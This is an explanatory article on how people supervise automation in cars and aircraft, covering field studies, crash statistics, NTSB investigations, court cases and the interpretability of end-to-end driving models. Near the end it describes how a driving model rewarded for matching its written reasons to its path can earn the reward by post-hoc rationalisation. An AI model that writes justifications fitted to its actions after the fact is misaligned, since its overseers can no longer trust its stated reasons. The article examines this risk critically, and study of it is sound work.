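Drivers handled their phones more as the weeks passed, whether or not the automation was on. They may have become comfortable in a borrowed car or forgotten about the camera. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which could account for most of its apparent rise.

The cars also issued more warnings as the loan went on. Among drivers who received any, the rate ranged from about one every half-hour to nearly two a minute. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance they could silence with a little pressure on the wheel. Cooper and colleagues took the increase in warnings to mean that drivers had become more relaxed about supervising.

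That is plausible, but 29 of the 30 drivers had cars that measured force on the steering wheel, not where the driver was looking. The warning would go off for an attentive driver with her hands in her lap but not for a daydreaming one with a hand resting on the wheel. More warnings may simply mean that drivers had learned how long they could let go of the wheel.

In surveys during the loan, the same drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving when the automation was on and had become more comfortable letting their minds wander. The video shows a much smaller difference. This may be partly because mind wandering is not visible on video. Drivers may also have remembered how relaxed they were on easy stretches and attributed it to the automation.

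Cooper and colleagues think their drivers kept up "functional vigilance", meaning enough attention to switch in and out of automated driving as the road required. Their evidence is about when people chose to use the feature, and they did not measure how many of the car's errors drivers caught. At 65 mph, 124 hours is about 8,000 miles. Over that distance, cars as reliable as the hypothetical System B would probably have made one error or none.

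### Glances, phones and habit

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, about half of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. Overall mental workload did not differ between manual and partially automated driving. Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, by about 0.5 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Whether they were in a simulator or a real car made no significant difference.

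Automation increased phone use and other distracting tasks by 0.76 in simulators but by only 0.11 on real roads, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Only three simulator samples contributed, so the exact size of the difference deserves little weight, but the difference fits the idea that people take more risks when they can't crash.

In a 2021 on-road study by Morando and colleagues, cited by Eddine and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% with the automation on. Over an hour, that is about seven more minutes of looking elsewhere. Not all of this is dangerous, since it includes looking at mirrors and instruments, and the length of each glance matters as much as the total. A two-second look at the touchscreen would use up all the time the driver in the earlier lorry example had to realise her car was not going to brake.

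The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, has studied how such habits develop. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation* covers four-week field trials of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, with groups of ten, ten and nine drivers. In the last two weeks, the estimated odds that a driver would be busy with a phone or other device, or have both hands off the wheel, were higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, two of the groups became more distracted or more inclined to let go of the wheel as the trial went on. The third was often distracted and often drove hands-free from the start.

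Growing familiarity can explain the results in the first two groups but not in the third. In a group of nine, two or three people who were always on their phones could produce the third group's result. If the drivers also switched Pilot Assist off in heavy traffic, as the Utah drivers did, the comparison with manual driving would exaggerate the system's effect. Switching it off in heavy traffic would not explain why the odds rose between the first two weeks and the second two, unless drivers also changed when they used it.

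Longer studies have also had mixed results. Vasta and Biondi describe 2021 work by Dunn and colleagues, who collected data for at least a year. A group of 30 drivers was more likely to do things that took their eyes or hands off driving when Level 2 features were on, but a group of 120 was not.

In a think-aloud study from Delft, expert users of Level 3 automation kept watching the road even though their role allowed them to look away. Having to describe their thoughts aloud gave them a reason to keep looking for something to describe, and experts know better than most owners what can go wrong. The study therefore shows that people can use Level 3 attentively, but not that they usually will.

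### Hands-free and city-street systems

The cars in the Utah study were 2017 to 2019 models, and the researchers analysed only motorway driving. Only one participant had a hands-free system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, which warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the hands-free features that carmakers now sell, and none about Level 2 systems that turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights.

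A hands-free feature removes a physical task that may help some drivers stay involved, but it also monitors their eyes instead of their hands. Where drivers look is a better indicator of attention, although a driver can look straight at a lorry while thinking about something else. Researchers would have to test which change has the larger effect.

Partial automation may increase drivers' workload on city streets. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said that Autopilot reduced their mental and physical workload on motorways. They said the beta version of Full Self-Driving, which also handled city streets, increased it because they had to be ready for the car to do the wrong thing at the worst moment. Most of these owners were technically minded early adopters, and they were describing unfinished software. If Endsley's automation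 conundrum holds, they will supervise the software less well as it improves, so interviews from the beta period cannot establish how they supervise it now.

### Crash rates

None of these studies covers enough driving to compare crash rates, but insurers and carmakers have records of far more driving. In 2024, IIHS reported that partial automation in Nissan and BMW models from the 2010s did not reduce crashes beyond what crash-avoidance features already achieved.

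The comparison with crash-avoidance features matters because cars with Level 2 automation usually also have automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the Level 2 feature is on. If researchers compared these cars with older ones that had neither, they would credit Level 2 automation with preventing crashes that emergency braking had prevented.

IIHS's finding makes a large safety benefit unlikely for those cars, but a small benefit or a small increase in danger could go undetected. Insurance claims and police reports generally show what equipment a car has, but not whether the driver was using it. Suppose a fifth of a car's crashes happen on motorways, its owner uses the feature for half of her motorway driving, and the feature prevents 20% of the crashes she would otherwise have while using it. Her total crash rate would fall by only 2%.

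Carmakers know when the automation is on, so they could avoid this problem. Tesla's safety reports have compared miles per crash on Autopilot with a much lower American average for all driving. But the two sets of miles were driven on different roads. The figures below are invented, with 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether or not the automation is on.

| Invented example | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles | Miles between crashes |
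|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 95% | 0.575 | 1.74 million |
| Manual driving | 30% | 1.55 | 645,000 |

With *s* as the share of miles on motorways, the crash rate in each row is

$$R = 0.5s + 2(1 - s)$$

The automated miles look 2.7 times as safe, entirely because of where people drove them.

Drivers and vehicles differ too. A new Tesla is less likely than a 15-year-old car to have a teenage driver, and its modern brakes and crash-avoidance features also protect the driver in manual driving. The definition of a crash can also bias the comparison. Tesla has counted crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while national figures for police-reported crashes include many in which no airbag inflates. Tesla has also attributed a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over from a failing system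 six seconds before impact and still crashes, the crash counts as manual.

A carmaker could correct for much of this by comparing its own customers in the same model on the same motorway, with one definition of a crash. But Cooper and colleagues found in their video that people switch the automation off when conditions get worse, so the manual miles would still include more of the rain, roadworks and heavy traffic. Complete records of who crashed, and in which mode, would not remove this bias, so they would only partly resolve Endsley and Sasangohar's complaint that nobody could properly compare Tesla's automation with manual driving.

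A carmaker could remove this problem by applying the Utah researchers' solution to a whole fleet. With owners' consent, it could disable the feature on randomly chosen days and compare all driving on those days with all driving on the others. Disabling the feature in software would work better than telling people not to use it, since Cooper and colleagues had to discard 26 videos from no-automation days because people had used the automation anyway. At 0.5 crashes per million miles, detecting a 20% difference in crash rate would take about 700 million miles of driving on each kind of day. That is far more than a university with five cars could ever collect, but a company with a million cars on the road could do it within months.

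## Accident investigations in the air and on the road

Accident investigators reconstruct individual accidents from recorders, wreckage and interviews, sometimes to within a fifth of a second. Researchers who compare crash rates need hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and still learn little about any one crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that can recommend changes but cannot order them, does much of the investigating. Some of its cases involve crews who misunderstood their automation and others involve drivers who had stopped watching it, though the two failures often occur together.

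### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. According to the American pilots' association AOPA, the pilot at the controls was an experienced Airbus captain still learning the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot watched from behind.

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was too high, and the captain wanted to descend. The aircraft's autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, was working normally. The table is based on NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, with details from AIN's *Asiana 214*.

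| What the captain did | Why | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected a mode called "flight level change" | To descend faster | Began to climb, because the crew had earlier set a target altitude of 3,000 feet and the aircraft was below it |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | To stop the climb | Switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed |
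| Pushed the nose down | To get back to the right path | Left the engines idling |
| Called for the flight directors, which display steering guidance, to go off | Asiana's procedure for visual approaches | Nothing. Switching both off at once would have made the autothrottle control speed again, but the crew never had both off together |

None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD. At 500 feet the speed was correct, at 137 knots, but it was dropping quickly. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

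The captain told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", Jacobsen reports in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. He was nearly right, since Cox, the NTSB investigator who led the work on flight operations, describes HOLD as an exception that Boeing made to an otherwise full-time autothrottle. In older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the power briefly had to disconnect the autothrottle first. With HOLD, he can move the levers without disconnecting it. But a pilot could easily take the name HOLD to mean that the system was holding his speed, when it meant that the engines would stay wherever he had left the levers.

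Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch their speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes. It also cited the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. It reasoned that this made a mode error more likely. The captain could fly ordinary flights using a rule that was almost always true, and nothing he had read or practised clearly showed him the exceptions.

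Misunderstanding is only part of the explanation, because the airspeed was on display the whole time, and any of the three pilots could have seen it falling without knowing anything about HOLD. But people check less often on things they believe a machine is handling, so the captain's mistaken belief probably weakened his monitoring too. The NTSB also blamed workload and fatigue. In its hearing slides, *Operational Factors*, it described the captain as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and recommended more manual flying. Bainbridge had made the same argument about control-room operators 30 years earlier.

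### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Asiana crew could have looked up HOLD, but the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash, had no chance to look up the automation involved in their accident. Their plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had added a function called MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. On both flights the sensor gave false readings. The pilots could counter each movement with a switch, but MCAS started again five seconds later.

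Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, which contributed to the Lion Air crash. The NTSB found the same year that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without simulating the sensor failure that would set it off. On the real flights, that failure also triggered warnings about stalling, speed and altitude, so the crews had to identify an unfamiliar problem amid several alarms.

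A monitor can sometimes fix a fault without knowing its cause. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the electric power to the tailplane and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots flew four months after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. They also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tailplane by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling crews about MCAS was necessary, but it did not ensure that they could control the aircraft when the system failed.

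### San Antonio

Road investigations have mostly dealt with drivers who were not watching. The most detailed, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two crashes about a week apart in 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

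The first crash happened shortly before ten in the evening on 24 February, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane. Investigators never found out why, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. Street lamps lit the road, some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of it from 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds, away. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, and she saw the collision in her mirror. The Honda's driver died.

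A camera on the Ford's steering column tracked the driver's gaze, and the car stored the last five seconds. The distances here assume that the car held a constant 74.7 mph, its speed at impact.

| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
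| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second in total, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier lorry example, he would have needed about 113 metres to stop. He came within that distance during his first glance up, although he could still have swerved or slowed down afterwards.

The car recorded the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Ford's driver monitoring system counted a driver as distracted only after more than five seconds of looking away continuously, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, look at the road for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road 4% of the time.

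The system had already detected twice that he was looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and had alerted him with a chime and a message. At the second alert the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. He presumably looked up, since the car recorded no further alert, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. A driver can respond to an alert by looking at the road and still look away before understanding what is on it.

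The NTSB's estimate that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds is slightly off. The first alert came only after he had looked away for at least five seconds, and most of that glance fell outside the 30 seconds, so the total fits a period of 34 to 37 seconds better. The total is also a minimum, because nothing recorded his shorter glances away before the final five seconds.

People can take in a lot from a short look if they expect trouble. In one experiment that the investigators cite, people needed less than half a second of video to detect hazards reliably when half the clips contained one. In another, only 1% of clips contained a hazard, and people missed it 57% of the time. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is even rarer. The second result supports the suspicion that simulator studies underestimate how much drivers miss.

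### What the manual left out

The Ford did not slow down, partly because of how Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control. Above 65 mph, the system ignores a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have already detected it moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on, but it acted only when radar and camera data together gave the highest level of confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

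The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. It warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, and that emergency braking might have trouble at night with vehicles whose tail lights were off. It also listed the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, including stationary ones.

Investigators ruled out inexperience as a factor in San Antonio. The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and he showed that he knew the system when Ford spoke to him afterwards. But he could have done all of that without learning that the cruise control ignores stopped cars at motorway speed, because he may never have come across one in his lane. Drivers notice when a car brakes oddly at the crest of a hill, but they can't see this limit on ordinary trips, and each uneventful trip makes it easier to assume that the car will stop for anything.

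The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance, which fits the evidence. But it also said that lack of familiarity played no part in either crash, though it acknowledged that it could not establish how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise. It showed only that the San Antonio driver knew how to use the system and what his duties were. It did not show whether he knew where the system would fail, which is the knowledge that matters most for a monitor.

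American rules will require better emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. The brakes will have to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance the rule implies for 62 mph. In the crash data the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

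### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving north through Philadelphia on Interstate 95 in a Ford with BlueCruise on. She was doing 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

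The monitoring system recorded the woman's eyes on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a single photograph, taken by the camera two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in an identical car, in the same posture, and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The camera measured the direction of the woman's eyes correctly, but it couldn't show what she was looking at because it sits on the steering column, facing the driver, and can't see what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

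She was probably using her phone, but this is unproven because investigators could not examine it and her records show no call or text at the moment of the crash. They are more certain that she had drunk alcohol. They estimated from a hospital sample that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 limit. A second sample contained cannabis, which may have impaired her further.

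Her speed left little time for any of this. The road curved, and the Elantra came into view about 160 metres away. A car at 72 mph needs about 106 metres to stop if the driver reacts in one second and brakes hard. That would have left an attentive driver 1.7 seconds to work out that the Elantra was stationary, compared with 5.5 seconds at 45 mph.

Even the 1.7 seconds depends on a clear view. Another car was ahead of the Ford in the same lane and swerved round the stopped vehicles at the last moment. The Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data from before the crash, so nobody knows when the other car moved out of the way. The NTSB concluded that the woman had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard. That conclusion is convincing for a driver at the speed limit but much less certain for one at 72 mph.

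The car itself detected the Elantra far too late, 0.4 seconds before impact and at the lowest confidence level. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds but never requested emergency braking.

Ford's design also let her speed. The Mach-E has cruise control that follows the speed limit, but BlueCruise worked without this feature, and drivers could set the feature to exceed the limit by as much as 20 mph. Investigators inferred that the feature was off. Even if it had been on and had detected the 45 mph signs, it would have allowed 65 mph. Hands-free driving also remained available in roadworks as long as the lanes stayed open and wide enough.

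How much the automation contributed is hard to determine. A drunk driver on her phone at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone is dangerous in any car, and crashes involving alcohol accounted for roughly 30% of American road deaths from 2020 to 2023. BlueCruise may have encouraged her to pick up the phone, but it may also have kept her in her lane earlier in the drive. The NTSB named impairment, distraction and overreliance together as causes. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, for missing a November 2024 deadline to require technology against drunk driving in new cars.

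### Crashes that nobody recorded

The investigators' main difficulty in these cases was obtaining records. In San Antonio, the module that stores BlueCruise's data saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Without the data, nobody knows whether the car's sensors detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, the module worked, but its pictures of the road were only 120 by 160 pixels. Neither car recorded whether the speed-limiting cruise control was on.

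Ford's technicians had to help extract and decrypt the available data, using a tool from the company that made the monitoring system. According to the NTSB, investigators could not even have determined that BlueCruise was on without the technicians' help. Federal law does not require cars to record whether such systems are on. A December 2024 rule lengthened the crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add any data about automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to propose requiring it. The European Union already requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing.

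Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum. The investigators told Ford about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened.

This affects the national figures. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 feature was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The rule covers crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a truck towed a vehicle away, or someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, Ford had reported 35, and nine companies had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's total was about 85% of all reports, although more than half of new 2023 models from nine other large carmakers could combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control.

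Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of crashes, and 83% of its reports started that way. Ford's data transmissions did not include whether an airbag had gone off. A company can report only the crashes it knows about, so the company that detects crashes best appears to have the most dangerous cars. Teslas may also crash more often with the automation on, or their owners may use it more. The reports do not show which of these explanations are correct, and the NTSB concluded that many crashes probably go unreported.

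### Earlier crashes

Before these crashes, the NTSB had investigated four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, starting with a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Each time, it found that the driver was inattentive because of overreliance on the system. The Williston driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. A driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone. Those cars monitored attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, and the NTSB asked carmakers for a better method. Ford's camera was better, but the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes revealed two ways a driver could get round it without covering the lens or tampering with anything.

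In March 2018 an Uber test car running experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, even though an operator was being paid to monitor the car. The NTSB reported that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and that it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly.

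### The inquiries into Tesla

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can press for recalls. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make sure drivers paid attention when using Autopilot. NHTSA has since concentrated on the system Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Teslas rely on cameras to drive, and NHTSA is investigating whether the cars detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view. The investigation began in 2024, after crashes in which the system had given drivers no warning. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. A camera that degrades without an alert is a clear example of a silent failure, because even a driver who can see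 the fog can't tell how much of the road the camera is missing.

NHTSA has also asked about the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed the sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the American site Electrek. Drivers in takeover experiments responded more slowly to requests without sound, so Tesla drivers may also respond more slowly to the silent warning.

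A second inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. It began with 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws with the system on. These incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes in the past decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

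The crash that drew the most attention in 2026 happened in June, when a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and went through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but in July the NTSB reported that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. He pressed it to 100%, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

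The pedal data make a software error an unlikely cause, but they do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have wanted to go faster, mistaken it for the brake, or misunderstood what the car would do when he pressed it. In the San Francisco crash, investigators could compare the recorded controls with the captain's account of what he believed, and they needed both to explain what happened.

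The Katy case is also a reason to be careful with a more recent one. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not yet confirmed that the system was active. If it was, they will need to find out why it did not stop the car, either for the cones or because the driver was asleep.

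### Blame in court

Investigators look for every cause they can find, because each may suggest a remedy. Courts decide who is liable, and two American cases ended very differently for the companies involved.

In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe death. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, so no jury heard the case, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Vasquez alone was held criminally responsible, although the NTSB had also criticised Uber, which had designed her monitoring job.

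In August 2025, a civil jury in Miami considered how far the driver and Tesla were each responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. He testified that he had still expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

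The jurors put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. They ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash and said it would appeal.

In both cases the human monitor had looked away from the road because of a phone. The outcomes differed partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether one defendant is guilty. They also differed because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to expect too much of Autopilot and had let them use it on roads it was not built for. By that argument, the manufacturer is partly responsible for a driver's mistaken mental model. Two cases are too few to establish how American courts will generally treat the issue.

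### What case reports can establish

Investigators study accidents, so they rarely hear about errors that someone caught. They learned about the Lion Air crew who landed safely only because the aircraft crashed the next day. The NTSB described the woman who changed lanes in San Antonio and the driver who swerved in Philadelphia only because someone behind them hit the stopped vehicles. There are no reports on BlueCruise drivers who looked up and braked in time.

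Suppose that 1,000 drivers using hands-free automation come upon a stopped car at night and 990 avoid it. If 980 would have avoided it when driving manually, the automation halves the number of crashes, but if 998 would have, it multiplies the number by five. An investigator who studied the ten crashes would write the same reports in both cases. The videos of sleeping Tesla drivers have the same limitation. CNA cites an NBC News count of 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, but nobody knows how many drivers were awake or how many slept without being filmed.

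Hindsight affects the explanations too. Many people glance repeatedly at a navigation screen, in all kinds of cars, and arrive safely, but after a crash people treat the same glances as evidence of overreliance. The evidence in the San Antonio case is stronger than most, because the driver twice looked away for at least five seconds at motorway speed, which is hard to do while steering. But there is no recording of how he behaved in the same car with BlueCruise switched off.

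Investigators can prove that a failure is possible, and one crash may be enough to prove a design flaw. The 0.2-second reset was part of Ford's software, so it applied to every car running that version. Anyone with a Mach-E and access to its monitoring data could repeat the phone test. Neither finding depends on how many drivers took advantage of the flaw.

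## Studies of the driving software: can its makers explain what it does?

The NTSB could explain why Ford's monitoring system accepted a driver who hardly looked at the road, because an engineer had written a rule that reset the timer after a glance of 0.2 seconds. A car that drives with a learned model may have no such rule to find, and if its makers cannot explain something it does, drivers and investigators cannot either.

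### One braking decision in two designs

A staged system divides driving among separate programs, each passing its results to the next. Suppose a car with such a system is driving at 108 km/h towards a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead.

| Stage | What it produces | Faults an engineer could find in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A box labelled "lorry", 150 metres ahead, speed zero | No box, or the label "bridge" |
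| Prediction | A forecast that the lorry will stay where it is | A forecast that it will drive off |
| Planning | A path that slows steadily and stops ten metres short | A path that keeps its speed despite the box |
| Control | A command to the brakes | Weaker braking than the plan required |

If a car with a staged design fails to brake, an engineer can read down the log to the first wrong entry. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes being able to pinpoint the faulty module as the design's main advantage. The NTSB relied on similar records when it reported that the software in Uber's test car had repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg before the car hit her.

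An engineer can use the log to find where the fault is, but may not be able to explain it. The perception stage is usually a neural network too, so the log may show that it labelled the lorry as a bridge but not why. Information also gets lost between stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that object detection typically passes on only a box and a label, without the surrounding context. For example, the planner may receive a box labelled "car" with no information that the car's door is opening.

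An end-to-end driving model does not have these separate stages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Purdue University that is small enough to follow. It divides a single camera image into 1,024 patches. It also encodes the car's last four seconds of motion and its route instruction (left, right or straight on) as a list of 384 numbers, which it updates four times using the patches. It then turns the list into 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, scores each one and picks the best.

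An engineer can inspect the image, the 384 numbers, the 50 paths and their scores. If the car did not brake, she can check whether any of the paths would have stopped it in time. If one would have, the scoring was at fault. Scoring was a weakness of this model, whose chosen path ranked on average about 17th of the 50 by closeness to what the human driver had done. But if none of the paths would have stopped the car, she cannot tell from the 384 numbers whether the model had detected a lorry.

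Many designs fall in between. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes end-to-end models with added intermediate outputs that people can inspect, such as a map of the surroundings. Such a map is useful, but a model could show a lorry correctly on it and still plan a path without using that information.

### Models that write out their reasons

Published papers are a better guide to where developers are heading than to what runs in any particular car. NVIDIA wrote in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that the industry was increasingly moving from staged to end-to-end designs, and Gagvani and colleagues name the British company Wayve as one putting end-to-end models on public streets.

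NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model, writes a short reason before it plans a path. For example, it might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian on a crossing, and then produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA trained and evaluated the model using data from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and has tested it in a car on city streets.

Whether the written reason can replace the log of a staged system depends partly on how the model learned to write it. Recordings of human driving show what drivers did but not why. NVIDIA's annotators watched the two seconds before a driver's decision and listed what might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds and wrote a reason. People verified about a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a similar method, in which several AI models suggest reasons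 for a recorded movement and the developers keep the one the models agree on. Both methods train the driving model to write the reasons an onlooker would guess for someone else's driving.

NVIDIA then trained the model further to make its sentences match its path. The model earned a reward of 1 if they matched, for example if the sentence mentioned slowing down when the path included it, and 0 otherwise. This improved consistency by 37%. But a model can also earn the reward by writing a sentence that fits the path it would have taken anyway. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns of this risk, which it calls post-hoc rationalisation.

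Some developers are moving away from written reasons. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that written reasons can make planning worse in some situations, and its model instead reasons in internal numbers that nobody can read directly.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can start by mapping which parts of its input a model uses. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Attention weights measure how much the model uses each part of its input to produce each part of its output.

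Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, measured attention in a model they had trained to reason in writing and then plan three seconds of driving. While the model wrote its reasoning, 11.5% of the attention in its final layer went to the camera images. While it planned the path, 1.8% went to the images, 19.4% to its own reasoning, and 27.0% to text that gave the car's speed, past positions and route.

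An input that receives a small share of attention could still decide the outcome, so these percentages do not prove what the model used. Song and colleagues therefore trained another version without camera images or written reasoning. It scored 92.5 out of 100 in simulated driving, compared with 92.4 for the full model. When they kept the images and reasoning but removed the text about speed, position and route, the score fell to 79.2. A model without cameras cannot respond to a red light, so the test must have included few situations that required sight, or penalised mistakes in them very little.

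Another method is to train a decoder to extract information from the model's internal numbers. Gagvani and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites those numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Many of the features fell into four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The researchers could recover the route instruction from these groups with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because the instruction was one of the model's inputs. The camera image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features on its own, and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

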